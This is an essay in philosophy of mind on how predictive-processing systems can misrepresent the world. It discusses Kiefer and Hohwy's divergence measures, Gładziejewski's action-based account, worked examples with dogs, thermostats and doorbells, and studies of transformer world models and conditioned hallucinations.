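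It is also unclear what c measures on a single occasion. The dog is either on a walk or in its pen. If c is 1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the other, KL(p||c) is infinite whenever the model gives the false one any probability, so a model that gave the truth 99 per cent would be as wrong as one that gave it 20 per cent. To avoid this, c has to describe how often each cause occurs in a certain type of circumstance, and we have to choose the type. Gładziejewski's definition raised the same question about which circumstances count.

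Kiefer and Hohwy describe both quantities as measures of average misrepresentation. On the 10 per cent of occasions when the dog is in its pen, the listener's posterior favours the truth even though her model is inaccurate in general. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that a model with an accurate structure will usually select true hypotheses, but such a model can still be wrong about a particular dog.

### "Dog-or-sheep" and ignorance

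In discussing the disjunction problem, Kiefer and Hohwy consider a system that has a single "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis for both animals. They argue that the system misrepresents a sheep to some extent when it applies this hypothesis to it, even though the system seems ignorant of the difference rather than mistaken, since a sheep is a dog or a sheep.

Suppose, with invented figures, that dogs are on average 40 centimetres tall and sheep 70, each with a standard deviation of 5, and that the two are equally common. The heights form two peaks. On Kiefer and Hohwy's account, a system with a single hypothesis for both animals will predict their heights using a single normal distribution, with a mean of 55 centimetres and a standard deviation of about 16. It expects 55 centimetres more than any other height, although hardly any animal is that tall, and assigns heights near 55 about 28 times their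 true probability. It also gives height a tenth of the precision it has within either species.

A system with separate hypotheses for dogs and sheep can represent both peaks. In bad light it may give each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, but it still treats the animal as definitely one or the other. Kiefer and Hohwy distinguish this uncertainty between two hypotheses from having a single disjunctive hypothesis. They compare the single hypothesis to geologists' concept of jade before anyone knew that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

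The example assumes that a hypothesis predicts a single peak. A dog-or-sheep hypothesis that predicted two would get the heights right but would still not capture how different features go together. If it treated height and sound as unrelated, it would predict that half of the dog-sized animals bleat. A system that learned which heights went with which sounds would in effect have learned to tell dogs from sheep, so Kiefer and Hohwy's conclusion also holds for a more flexible model.

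They describe the system with one hypothesis as underfitted, meaning that its model is too simple for the world. In another of their examples, a listener has learned exactly where a sound comes from, and then its apparent location starts to change. Bayesian updating multiplies each prediction error by a weight:

weight = precision of the input / (precision of the prior + precision of the input)

If the prior has a precision of 9 and the input a precision of 1, the input's weight is 0.1. When the dog leaves its pen and barks 100 metres away, the listener moves her estimate by only 10 metres. A richer model that included the owner who walks the dog could lower the prior's precision to 1 when the owner appears. The weight would then rise to 0.5, and the estimate would move by 50 metres. Because the simpler model leaves out the owner, it treats a real change in the dog's position as noise.

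An overfitted model makes the opposite mistake of treating noise as a real cause. If dogs and sheep didn't differ in any important way, but the ones a learner met seemed by chance to fall into two groups, a model with two categories would fit her past observations better than a model with one, but predict new observations worse. Kiefer and Hohwy count this as a straightforward case of misrepresentation, since the model posits causes that don't exist.

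Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and structural misrepresentation, and expect both underfitting and overfitting to increase the internal and external measures on average. This seems right about the structure of the model, but their formulas don't always reflect it. Suppose the only alternative to "dog-or-sheep" is "no animal". When the system sees a sheep in good light, it gives "dog-or-sheep" a probability of nearly 1. The actual probability that the animal is a dog or a sheep is also 1, so the external measure is almost zero. To detect the mistake about heights, we must also compare the model's likelihoods with the world's. Their description of c allows this comparison, since it covers how real causes affect sensory input as well as each other. The internal measure may even decrease, because exact inference is easier in a simple model.

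On their account, a person can be ignorant without misrepresenting anything. Suppose someone can't see whether an animal is a dog or a sheep, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the two are equally common in such conditions, her external measure is zero, because her probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 99 per cent of the animals seen in those conditions are sheep, the same even split gives an external measure of 1.614 nats. That is less than the 4.503 nats of a model that is 99 per cent confident of a dog in the same conditions, but more than the 0.637 nats of a model that is 99 per cent confident of a sheep where dogs and sheep are equally common. On this measure, being undecided when one animal is far more common can count as a greater misrepresentation than being almost certain when both are equally common.

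## Is a mismatch inside the system an error about the world?

We can calculate a KL divergence between the outcome distributions of two loaded dice, although neither die is wrong about anything. Likewise, a prediction error is the difference between two signals, and it is an error about a tiger only if at least one of those signals relates to tigers.

A mismatch between a system's internal states does not explain how the system can be wrong about the world. If the states being compared have no content, the mismatch is merely a difference between them. If they have content, they can already be true or false, and whatever gave them that content explains most of how they can misrepresent.

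Kiefer and Hohwy accept that error requires content. As they point out, one person can contradict another only if both have said something. A mismatch can therefore reveal or measure misrepresentation only in states that have content for some reason other than the mismatch. The dispute is about whether the states of a predictive system have content and, if so, where it comes from.

### What a thermostat lacks

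A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 degrees registers a difference of 3 and switches the heating on. Like a system capable only of active inference, it keeps its "prediction" of 20 fixed and changes the room until the reading fits. It never lowers the setting to match the room. The setting works as a goal, so a cold room doesn't make it false.

The thermometer reading is a better candidate for something that could be false. If a nearby lamp warms the thermometer to 21 degrees while the room stays at 17, the heating stays off. The owner would say the reading is wrong, but nothing in the thermostat registers this, just as nothing in the Watt governor registers a slipping belt.

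Suppose we replace the thermostat with a controller that has a model of the room. Engineers often build such controllers with a Kalman filter, which combines an estimate with noisy readings. As Wanja Wiese notes in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, common versions of this method also calculate prediction errors. The controller estimates that the room is at 17.0 degrees, and according to its model the heater adds 0.1 degrees a minute, so it predicts a reading of 17.1 a minute later. The thermometer then shows 17.5, so the prediction error is 0.4. If the controller gives this error a weight of 0.25, it raises its estimate to 17.2.

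If the reading then jumps to 21 within a minute, a controller whose model includes the lamp can attribute the jump to the lamp, because the heater couldn't have warmed the room so quickly. It can keep its estimate of the room's temperature near 17 and leave the heating on.

Both devices subtract one number from another, but the thermostat's 20 degrees comes from a dial, while the controller computes its prediction from the relations between heater, lamp, room and thermometer. Dolega makes a similar point about the lowest levels of a predictive hierarchy. They detect errors, but they also use them to update estimates of hidden causes, from which they generate their next predictions.

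If an exploited resemblance is enough for content, then the controller probably represents the room in a very modest way. Some critics think this standard makes representation too common. Kiefer and Hohwy answer that only quite complex systems can represent deeply hidden causes, so cases that resemble human representation are rare. A predictive system differs from a thermostat in its model, though the error signal may be just as simple in both.

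### Two senses of "prediction"

An early objection, which Kiefer and Hohwy attribute to Anderson and Chemero, is that the theory relies on an ambiguity in the word "predict". When a forecaster predicts rain, her prediction is about the weather. When neuroscientists say that one group of neurons predicts the activity of another, they may mean only that the first group's activity is correlated with later activity in the second. A theorist who moves from the second sense to the first without argument is assuming that the neurons' activity has content.

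Kiefer and Hohwy reply that we can describe the same signal in two ways. We can describe a prediction as a neural signal that travels down to a lower area of the brain, which compares it with the activity there. We can also describe it by its content, for example as a prediction that a dog will bark. It has this content because of its place in the whole network of causes. The two descriptions are connected because a neural state generally couldn't have its particular content without its particular causal role, which includes anticipating nearby activity.

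If their theory of content is right, this answers the charge of ambiguity. But a signal can be correct under one description and not under the other. Suppose a listener's brain adopts the hypothesis that a dog is nearby and predicts the activity a bark would produce.

| What happens | Predicted and actual activity | "There is a dog nearby" |
|---|---|---|
| A dog barks | Match | True |
| Someone plays a recording of a bark, with no dog nearby | Match | False |
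| A hoarse dog makes an odd noise | Don't match | True |
| A sheep bleats, with no dog nearby | Don't match | False |

Kiefer and Hohwy recognise both kinds of error. A prediction can fail to account for the signal at the level below, or it can fail to fit the world. They point out that in practice we often assess one representation by comparing it with another that we presume to be true. This works well when the second representation is reliable, but a mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and both may be wrong even when they agree. The sensory signal is a fairly reliable standard because the world causes it, but a recording of barking can cause the same signal as a dog.

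### Are priors only biases?

Nico Orlandi denies that the parts of a predictive system have content. In passages that Kiefer and Hohwy quote, Orlandi describes priors and likelihoods as features that evolution or development has built into the visual system and that incline it towards certain states. On this view, a prior is a bias without content, like the tendency of a door hung at a slight angle to swing shut.

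A circle that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump if the light comes from above and like a dent if it comes from below. A Bayesian might say that we see a bump because our visual system assumes that light usually comes from above. According to Dolega, Orlandi uses an example of this kind to argue that such general assumptions, even together with likelihoods, can't narrow the possibilities down to one. The sensory signal has to do this, by carrying information about the regularities of natural scenes. In ordinary conditions with little noise, we could then explain what someone sees without mentioning priors.

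Kiefer and Hohwy agree that a single prior isn't like a map, but they think the whole network of hypotheses is. They also argue that Orlandi's explanation leaves out a step. People may see a single contour because a single contour is the most likely cause of the pattern on their retinas, but that likelihood can affect what they see only through something in their brains. Kiefer and Hohwy think this something is a model that mirrors the world's causes. Orlandi could say that well-adjusted biases are enough, but Kiefer and Hohwy reply that the hard part is explaining how the brain comes to respond in the right way.

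Biases seem a good explanation when a fixed response suits a stable environment. They are less convincing when a system can use what it has learned without any input. Dolega's example is the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns in two alternating phases. In the "wake" phase it processes real inputs. In the "sleep" phase it generates its own inputs and uses them to adjust its connections. Dolega argues that biases between the network's parts can't fully explain this, because the network uses the structure it has learned when the things it learned about are absent.

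Orlandi's objection is stronger for the intermediate levels of a hierarchy. Orlandi holds that predictions in early vision are only "states produced for checking the level below them", and that errors signal only that the system needs to adjust itself. Orlandi allows that the output of the whole visual system can stand in for the world.

Dolega rejects this view of the lowest level, whose variables estimate the external causes of sensory signals, but finds a similar problem higher up. The third level predicts the activity of the second. Its variables might estimate causes in the world or only what the second level receives from the first. In some versions of the theory, the neighbouring levels completely determine the state of each level, so we can't settle the question by examining how a level works. A defender of the theory can reply that the chain of predictions ends at the senses, so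 every level indirectly models the causes of sensory input. But this reply doesn't settle whether a given mismatch is an error about something in the world, such as a dog, or about the activity of other neurons.

This problem matters more for Kiefer and Hohwy than for Gładziejewski. Kiefer and Hohwy hold that the prediction errors at each level are genuine representational errors. Gładziejewski can allow some levels to model only other levels, as long as the hypotheses that guide action are about the world.

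### Information and content

Kirchhoff and Robertson argue that KL divergence amounts to covariance and so doesn't establish content. They use this argument to support an enactive account of predictive processing, which describes how the brain updates its states without treating those states as representations.

The step from divergence to covariance needs care. One well-known link between them is mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. It is the KL divergence of the two variables' joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. If X and Y are jointly normal and have a correlation of ρ, then:

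mutual information = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats, and a correlation of zero gives zero. In this case, a KL divergence measures how strongly two things vary together. But Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure compares two distributions over the causes of a single input, such as one bark. Covariance describes how things vary together across many occasions, so this link doesn't show that the internal measure is a measure of covariance.

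Kirchhoff and Robertson don't need that step, since the loaded dice example already shows that the divergence can't provide content. But Kiefer and Hohwy derive content from the model's structure instead. They expect a good model's parameters to covary with things in the world, and think this covariation can help us work out what the model represents, but they don't think it makes the model a representation. To defend a non-representational account, Kirchhoff and Robertson also need to argue that the model's structure doesn't provide content.

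The distinction between mathematical and cognitive content, which Wiese takes from the philosopher Frances Egan, helps to explain why one formula can apply both to dice and to beliefs about dogs. Egan's example is a cash register. If a customer buys an apple and a pear for 1 euro each, the register goes into two states that each stand for the number 1, and these cause it to go into a state that stands for 2. These numbers are the mathematical contents, while the two prices and the total owed are the cognitive contents. If someone used the same machine to count votes, only the cognitive contents would change.

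The mathematics does rule out some interpretations. Doubling the first price would give the right total for the apple and the pear, but we can't say the register does this, because it adds. Wiese argues that the more specific a computational model is, the fewer interpretations it allows. But most current models of predictive processing are too general for anyone to derive cognitive contents from them. Similarly, the controller's error of 0.4 is only a number until something connects it to the temperature of a particular room.

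Egan treats cognitive content as a gloss we add because it helps us explain what a system can do. If she is right, a mismatch is an error about the world only under a description we find useful. Wiese uses her distinction but doesn't commit to this conclusion.

Wiese also points out that a system can carry out Bayesian inference without representing any probabilities. The controller updated its estimate using a prediction, a reading and a weight, and didn't need a state that stood for the probability that the room was at 17.2 degrees. A theorist could still describe the controller as having a distribution q and calculate how far it diverged from the exact posterior. This makes it less obvious that Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure compares two things that the system itself represents. They can reply that an estimate and its precision specify a normal distribution, so a system that has both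 has the distribution implicitly.

### Does anything in the brain have the right structure?

If content comes from the structure of the model, the brain has to contain that structure. Facchin objects that Gładziejewski compares the world with a mathematical graph rather than a physical vehicle. Facchin adds that an abstract graph has no causal powers, so a brain couldn't exploit its resemblance to anything.

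Someone might try to repair the argument by saying that if part of the brain resembles the graph, and the graph resembles the world, then perhaps that part of the brain resembles the world. Facchin replies that the graphs neuroscientists have matched to the cortex show how signals pass between areas of the brain. They don't depict tigers or anything else in the environment, so the second resemblance is missing. These graphs also seem to rest on the assumption that the brain has representations to make inferences with, so using them as evidence that it does would be circular. Even with a more suitable graph, the repair would work only if the relations the brain shares with the graph were the same ones the graph shares with the world, which they might not be.

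Artificial neural networks don't provide the missing evidence either. Theorists often say that such a network stores its generative model in the strengths of its connections. When one network learns to recognise both dogs and sheep, information about both is usually spread over the same connections. Gładziejewski adopts a definition of structural resemblance that pairs each part of the vehicle with exactly one part of what it represents, but a connection that helps store information about both animals has no single counterpart.

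This argument concerns connections, but the relevant structure might lie in patterns of activity instead. Rats' place cells are an encouraging example, since cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. They suggest that a brain can contain a physical structure of the right kind, but not that the generative models in predictive processing are such structures. Facchin concludes that we currently lack an adequate justification for claiming that these models are structural representations, which seems right.

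The objection is most damaging to Gładziejewski, because structural similarity is the first of the four properties his case rests on. Kiefer and Hohwy can partly answer it because, as Facchin notes, they take content to depend on functional roles inside the system, and physical brain states certainly have causal roles. But Kiefer and Hohwy also need the network of these roles to resemble the network of causes in the world, and whether it does is an empirical question.

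Dolega calls for moderation for similar reasons. He accepts that the structures in predictive processing work as models, but thinks it is too early to say whether, or how accurately, their features correspond to the environment. One way forward is to look for physical structures whose correspondence with the world is as clear as that of place cells. Another is to treat the contents we ascribe to these models as useful for explanation, without claiming that the brain really has them.

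### Success in the world or a role in the model?

Gładziejewski explains what connects a mismatch to the world differently from Kiefer and Hohwy. He relies on action. Trying to hug a tiger produces a large prediction error because of how tigers behave, and the part of the brain that registers the error only has to react to it. Anderson and Chemero's objection therefore does little to weaken his account of how a system detects its errors, but he still has to show that the hypothesis behind the action has content.

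He has a different problem, because his definition of misrepresentation measures an action's failure by its prediction error. If a successful action is just one that reduces prediction error, the appeal to action leads back to a mismatch between signals. To avoid this circle, he needs a standard of success that doesn't depend on the person's predictions. He could base one on his view that organisms reduce prediction error to stay out of states that threaten their survival. A tiger that mauls her harms her whatever she predicted, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's rat either reaches its food or doesn't. By such a standard, though, prediction error is only an imperfect indicator of failure.

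Kiefer and Hohwy start from the content of the model and then bring in the actual world as a standard of comparison. This lets them explain errors that have no connection with successful action. Suppose a novelist has written that the station in an invented town is north of the river, and later imagines it to the south. She has misrepresented the town as she described it, although her mistake won't make any action fail. Gładziejewski's definition doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to hypotheses that perceptual inference has selected.

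Kiefer and Hohwy's internalism makes other cases harder. Two listeners in different villages could have identical models, hear identical barks, and each assign a probability of 0.8 to the dog being in its pen. If the dog is in its pen in the first village but on a walk in the second, the listeners' hypotheses still have the same roles and so the same content, and their internal measures are equal. Kiefer and Hohwy can say that the first listener's estimate favours the truth and the second's doesn't, because they compare each estimate with the listener's own surroundings.

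But nothing in the first listener's model makes her own village the right standard, since the model fits the other village equally well. Her village seems to be the right standard because she is hearing a dog there and would look for it there. Kiefer and Hohwy do say that perception and action are the contexts in which we compare a model with the actual environment. Their account therefore needs a link to the world like the one Gładziejewski describes for a mismatch to be an error about this particular dog.

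Gładziejewski's account depends on the structure of the model. When the person tries to hug the tiger and fails, the failure indicates that she was wrong about something, but not whether she was wrong about what the animal was or how far away it was. Her mistake was about what the animal was because she acted on the hypothesis that it was a toy, and that hypothesis was about a toy because of its place in her model.

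## When does a system predict well and still get the world wrong?

A person who tries to hug a tiger can learn from the result because her model made a prediction that turned out false. If a model with the wrong structure made the same predictions as one with the right structure, she would have no error to learn from. Kiefer and Hohwy allow that two very different networks of causes could in principle produce the same sensory inputs, but they call the chance of this "negligible" in real cases. They expect a system that keeps reducing its prediction error to end up with an accurate model of the world, and that expectation depends on the chance being negligible.

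### Two models that predict alike

Suppose two dogs, Rex and Bella, live in neighbouring houses. Each evening a listener notes whether each dog barked, but not which barked first. Rex barks on 40 per cent of evenings. Bella barks on 75 per cent of the evenings when Rex does and on 25 per cent of the others. The listener concludes that Rex sets Bella off. If A is Rex's barking and B is Bella's, then:

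P(B) = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45

P(A | B) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

P(A | not B) = 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18

Her neighbour thinks that Bella sets Rex off. In his model, Bella barks on 45 per cent of evenings, and Rex barks on 67 per cent of those evenings and 18 per cent of the others. Both models give a probability of 0.30 to both dogs barking, 0.10 to Rex alone, 0.15 to Bella alone and 0.45 to neither. No record of ordinary evenings, however long, could favour one model over the other. The same is true whatever the figures, because Bayes' rule can convert any model in which A causes B into one in which B causes A, with the same predictions.

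The two models make different predictions about what would happen if someone interfered. Suppose the listener can make Bella bark by ringing a doorbell that Rex can't hear. If Rex sets Bella off, Rex will still bark with his usual probability of 0.4 when the bell rings. If Bella sets Rex off, he will bark with probability 0.67. A passing fox that sets off both dogs would also explain the barking on evenings when nobody rings a bell, and the listener can test for this by also ringing a bell that Bella can't hear to make Rex bark.

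| What connects the barking | Rex barks when she hears Bella | Rex barks when she makes Bella bark | Bella barks when she makes Rex bark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex sets Bella off | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Bella sets Rex off | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| A fox sets both off | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If she rings Bella's bell on 30 evenings and Rex barks on 12 of them, that result is about 86 times as probable if Rex sets Bella off as it is if Bella sets Rex off.

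Kiefer and Hohwy could reply that real inputs are much richer than this, and that observing more variables rules out more structures. Suppose a third dog, Max, also sets Bella off, and Rex and Max bark independently of each other. A model in which Bella sets off both of them wrongly predicts that Rex and Max will tend to bark on the same evenings. But sometimes more than one structure still fits. If Rex sets off Bella and Bella sets off Max, a model that reverses both links will fit every evening equally well.

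Action can therefore reveal errors that perceptual inference alone would miss, which supports looking for signs of error in the results of actions, as Gładziejewski does. But some actions don't help. If the listener opens a window to hear better, she changes her input but not what the dogs do. If she rings Bella's bell only on evenings when Rex is already barking, Rex will have barked every time she rings, whichever model is right. To find out which is right, she has to make Bella bark at times that don't depend on Rex.

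Kiefer and Hohwy's external measure can also miss a reversed cause. If Rex really makes Bella bark, the neighbour has the causes backwards, but on hearing Bella he gives Rex's barking a probability of 0.67, which is the actual frequency, so the divergence is zero. It becomes 0.145 nats only if we compare his model with what happens when someone makes Bella bark. Their provisional requirement that the two networks of causes match would detect the reversed link, but by that standard his model would not resemble the world at all, which seems too harsh.

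The same limit applies to machines that learn from recordings. *World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that model how an environment changes, concludes that learning to predict the next step from observational data is not, in general, enough to identify causal relationships.

### A map of Manhattan

A system can also predict well with a bad map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. They used data on real taxi rides to generate routes through a Manhattan street network of 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained the transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest paths, one from random walks, and one from "noisy" shortest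 paths, for which the researchers randomly varied the street lengths to imitate traffic.

All three transformers did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all the turns they ranked highest were legal, and the shortest-path transformer found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a system tracks the board. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because few positions have a full column.

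They therefore used a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the legal ways of continuing them are the same. The transformers often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. The shortest-path transformer scored 0.10, where a perfect score is 1.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk transformer's routes. It had physically impossible streets, including some labelled north-west that ran east and others that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to real routes at the transformer's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the transformer's map wasn't just the result of occasional errors in using a correct one.

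In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk transformer's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could tell from this activity when the taxi was at a given intersection, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The transformer also used this information. When they edited its activity to move the taxi to another intersection, the next move was right for the new location in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes. When they inserted random intersections instead, the figure was 8 per cent.

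According to Beckmann and colleagues, the transformer has an accurate map but sometimes misrepresents its position on it. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different one can take over. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The routes alone had suggested that the map was inaccurate.

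The transformers trained on shortest paths have poor maps. In the table below, the last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues and the others from Vafa and colleagues. To create the detours, the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the transformer's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Compression score | Intersections reliably decoded |
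|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 6% | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 4% | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues had decoded the taxi's location correctly in more than 90 per cent of examples for all three transformers. That figure averages over examples and comes from a different decoding method, so it doesn't directly conflict with the last column, which counts the intersections that can be decoded reliably.

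Random walks include turns that no sensible driver would take, so they record what happens after many more kinds of action. This probably helps explain why the transformer trained on them had the better map, just as a listener learns more by ringing doorbells than by waiting for dogs to bark. Network size can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer trained on noisy shortest paths was just as large. However, it saw only 31 million routes, compared with 91 million for the random-walk transformer.

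Vafa and colleagues also prove a result that partly supports Kiefer and Hohwy. If a transformer allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal route, it generates all the legal routes and no others, so any error in its map can't affect which routes it allows. But the legal routes include absurd ones that never appear among shortest paths, and near-perfect prediction on ordinary routes doesn't guarantee this result. Kiefer and Hohwy's claim is plausible for a system that predicts perfectly in every situation it could bring about, but much less plausible for one that predicts almost perfectly in the situations it usually encounters.

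### Orbits without forces

Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is an older example. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that it accurately predicted what observers on Earth would see in the solar system, but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. If that were true, the Moon would sometimes look twice as wide. Anyone could see that it doesn't, but an astronomer who checked only the Moon's position in the sky would have missed the error.

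Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a similar gap in a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

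This test shows how the transformer extends what it has learned to a new task, but not directly how it predicted the orbits accurately. The transformer may have relied on some regularity other than a false law of gravity.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the experiment encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The transformer began with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it learned their arrangement only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation with one planet, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up.

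What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The transformer with the longer history also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two.

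A system that chose between these two models by prediction error would therefore choose the one that represents the force less precisely. The planets in the simulation do move in ellipses, so the ellipse model isn't exactly wrong. But it describes a planet's path without explaining what keeps the planet on it, and the theories of Gładziejewski and of Kiefer and Hohwy require a generative model to mirror causes. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force model would work in situations very different from the training data. If a second star passed by, for instance, the planet would leave its ellipse, and the resulting prediction error would reveal what the ellipse model had left out.

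These results also call for some caution because Liu and colleagues only read the internal activity. Beckmann and colleagues also edited internal activity, which gives better evidence that a network uses the structure they found.

### When expectations override the input

The transformers with poor maps received little prediction error on ordinary routes. A brain can also get the world wrong when it receives a large prediction error but gives it too little weight. This is how many researchers explain perceptual hallucinations, in which a person perceives something that isn't there.

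Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested the idea in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They taught people to associate a picture with a sound, then checked whether they reported hearing the sound when it was absent. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the task. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, participants see a checkerboard while a tone plays at one of three faint levels or doesn't play at all. They press a button to say whether they heard a tone, and hold it down longer the more confident they are. Trials without a tone become more common as the task goes on.

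Powers and colleagues compared four groups of people, divided by whether they heard voices in daily life and whether they had sought treatment. The voice-hearers were significantly more likely to hear tones that weren't there, whether or not they had sought treatment. A computational model of the responses suggested that people who hallucinated relied more on their prior expectations and less on the sound itself.

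Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose the checkerboard leads two people to expect a tone of loudness 10, but the actual loudness is 0. The first person's prior has a precision of 1 and her input a precision of 4, so she gives the prediction error a weight of 4/5 and lowers her estimate to 2. The second person's prior has a precision of 9 and his input a precision of 1, so he gives the error a weight of 1/10 and lowers his estimate only to 9. Both brains register the same prediction error of 10, but the second person still hears a tone.

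*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* explains that the same imbalance could arise from too much confidence in the prior or too little in the senses. In the example, the estimate depends only on the ratio of the two precisions.

This kind of error is hard to self-detect because the faulty weighting produces the false perception and also weakens the evidence against it. To correct the weighting, the second person's brain would have to learn from the errors it is discounting. His best chance is a check that doesn't rely on the same estimate of precision, such as looking at whether the loudspeaker is switched on. But according to *Dynamic predictive templates in perception*, strong expectations may also help people interpret noisy but predictable input, and cause false perceptions when they become too strong.

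Later studies mostly support the original finding. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that people at high risk of psychosis also show stronger conditioned hallucinations. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested 447 people online, using pictures of spiders or flowers in place of the checkerboard. People more prone to hallucinate in daily life more often reported hearing tones that were not played and relied more on their priors, but both effects were small, with standardised coefficients of about 0.15 and 0.13.

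It is less clear which expectations matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes that some studies point to a general expectation of hearing speech in noise rather than greater sensitivity to expectations learned in the experiment.

Participants might also become more willing to say "yes" without hearing anything. Martin and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, partly because in earlier brain-imaging studies, conditioned hallucinations engaged areas that respond to real tones.

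Their study also suggests that people can unlearn these expectations. Among participants who saw spiders, those with a stronger fear of spiders seemed to report hearing more tones that weren't played early in the task and fewer later, when the pictures had become a worse guide to the tones. The researchers suggest that fear made these participants update their beliefs faster, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the data. People prone to hallucinate reported more of these absent tones throughout, and the study found no significant difference in how their reports changed over time. So the evidence doesn't show that people with strong priors can't correct them.

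### An accurate model that predicts badly

A system can also have a large prediction error when its model is right. If a dog barks on half of evenings, at random, even a system with a perfect model of the barking can't reliably predict whether the dog will bark on a given evening.

We can separate this kind of error from misrepresentation. Let c now be the actual distribution of the inputs and p the model's distribution. If we measure the error on each occasion as −log p, the average error is:

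−Σ c log p = −Σ c log c + Σ c log(c/p)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the input, which measures how unpredictable it is. The second is the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the model's. A better model can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, and the system receives only their sum.

| Actual rate of barking | Rate in the model | Entropy | Divergence | Average error | Error the model expects |
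|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.441 | 0.611 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The perfect model in the first row has a larger average error than the inaccurate model in the second. A system can do better by comparing its average error with the error its model predicts. In the second row the two differ, a sign that the model is wrong. But the comparison fails in the third row, because a model that gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5 always has an error of 0.693, whether or not the dog barks. The system would have to detect that the dog barks on far fewer than half of all evenings.

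A changing world can also produce sudden errors. Suppose a dog either goes for a walk every evening or stays in every evening, and each day there is a 5 per cent chance that its owner switches routines. An accurate model will assign a probability of 0.95 to the dog doing the same as the day before. Its error is about 0.05 on most days but 3.0 on the day of a switch. The system should then change its hypothesis about the current routine and keep its model as it is. If it concluded that switches were much more common than it had thought, it would make the model less accurate.

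Neither account has to treat these errors as faults in the model. For Gładziejewski, a hypothesis misrepresents only if it also doesn't correspond to the actual cause. Kiefer and Hohwy's external measure is zero when the model's probabilities match the actual ones.

### Inputs that always match

In the extreme case, a machine supplies all of a person's sensory input and always sends what her model predicts. She seems to see a dog, reaches out and feels fur, although there is no dog. She can't discover the error by acting, because the machine also controls the results she senses. If she rings a doorbell, for example, it controls what she hears next. Her prediction error stays low, and she has no evidence that anything is wrong.

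Hohwy, who defends a version of predictive processing, says that we could compare our perceptions with their causes only if we could "impossibly jump outside the skull". Anderson replies in *Of Bayes and Bullets* that this kind of scepticism counts against Hohwy's theory, because a theory with sceptical consequences must contain a mistake. He blames the assumption that perception works by building an internal model of the world. He thinks perception serves to guide action, and that the brain may use Bayesian updating as an artillery computer does, to adjust its settings without believing anything.

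But this wouldn't help the person in the machine. Even if her brain only adjusted its settings to guide her actions, the machine could supply inputs that made every adjustment seem successful. No account of error detection could give her a way to discover the deception, and Bickhard's criterion requires only fallible detection. Her case therefore shows a limit of self-detection but doesn't refute either account of how a system detects its errors.

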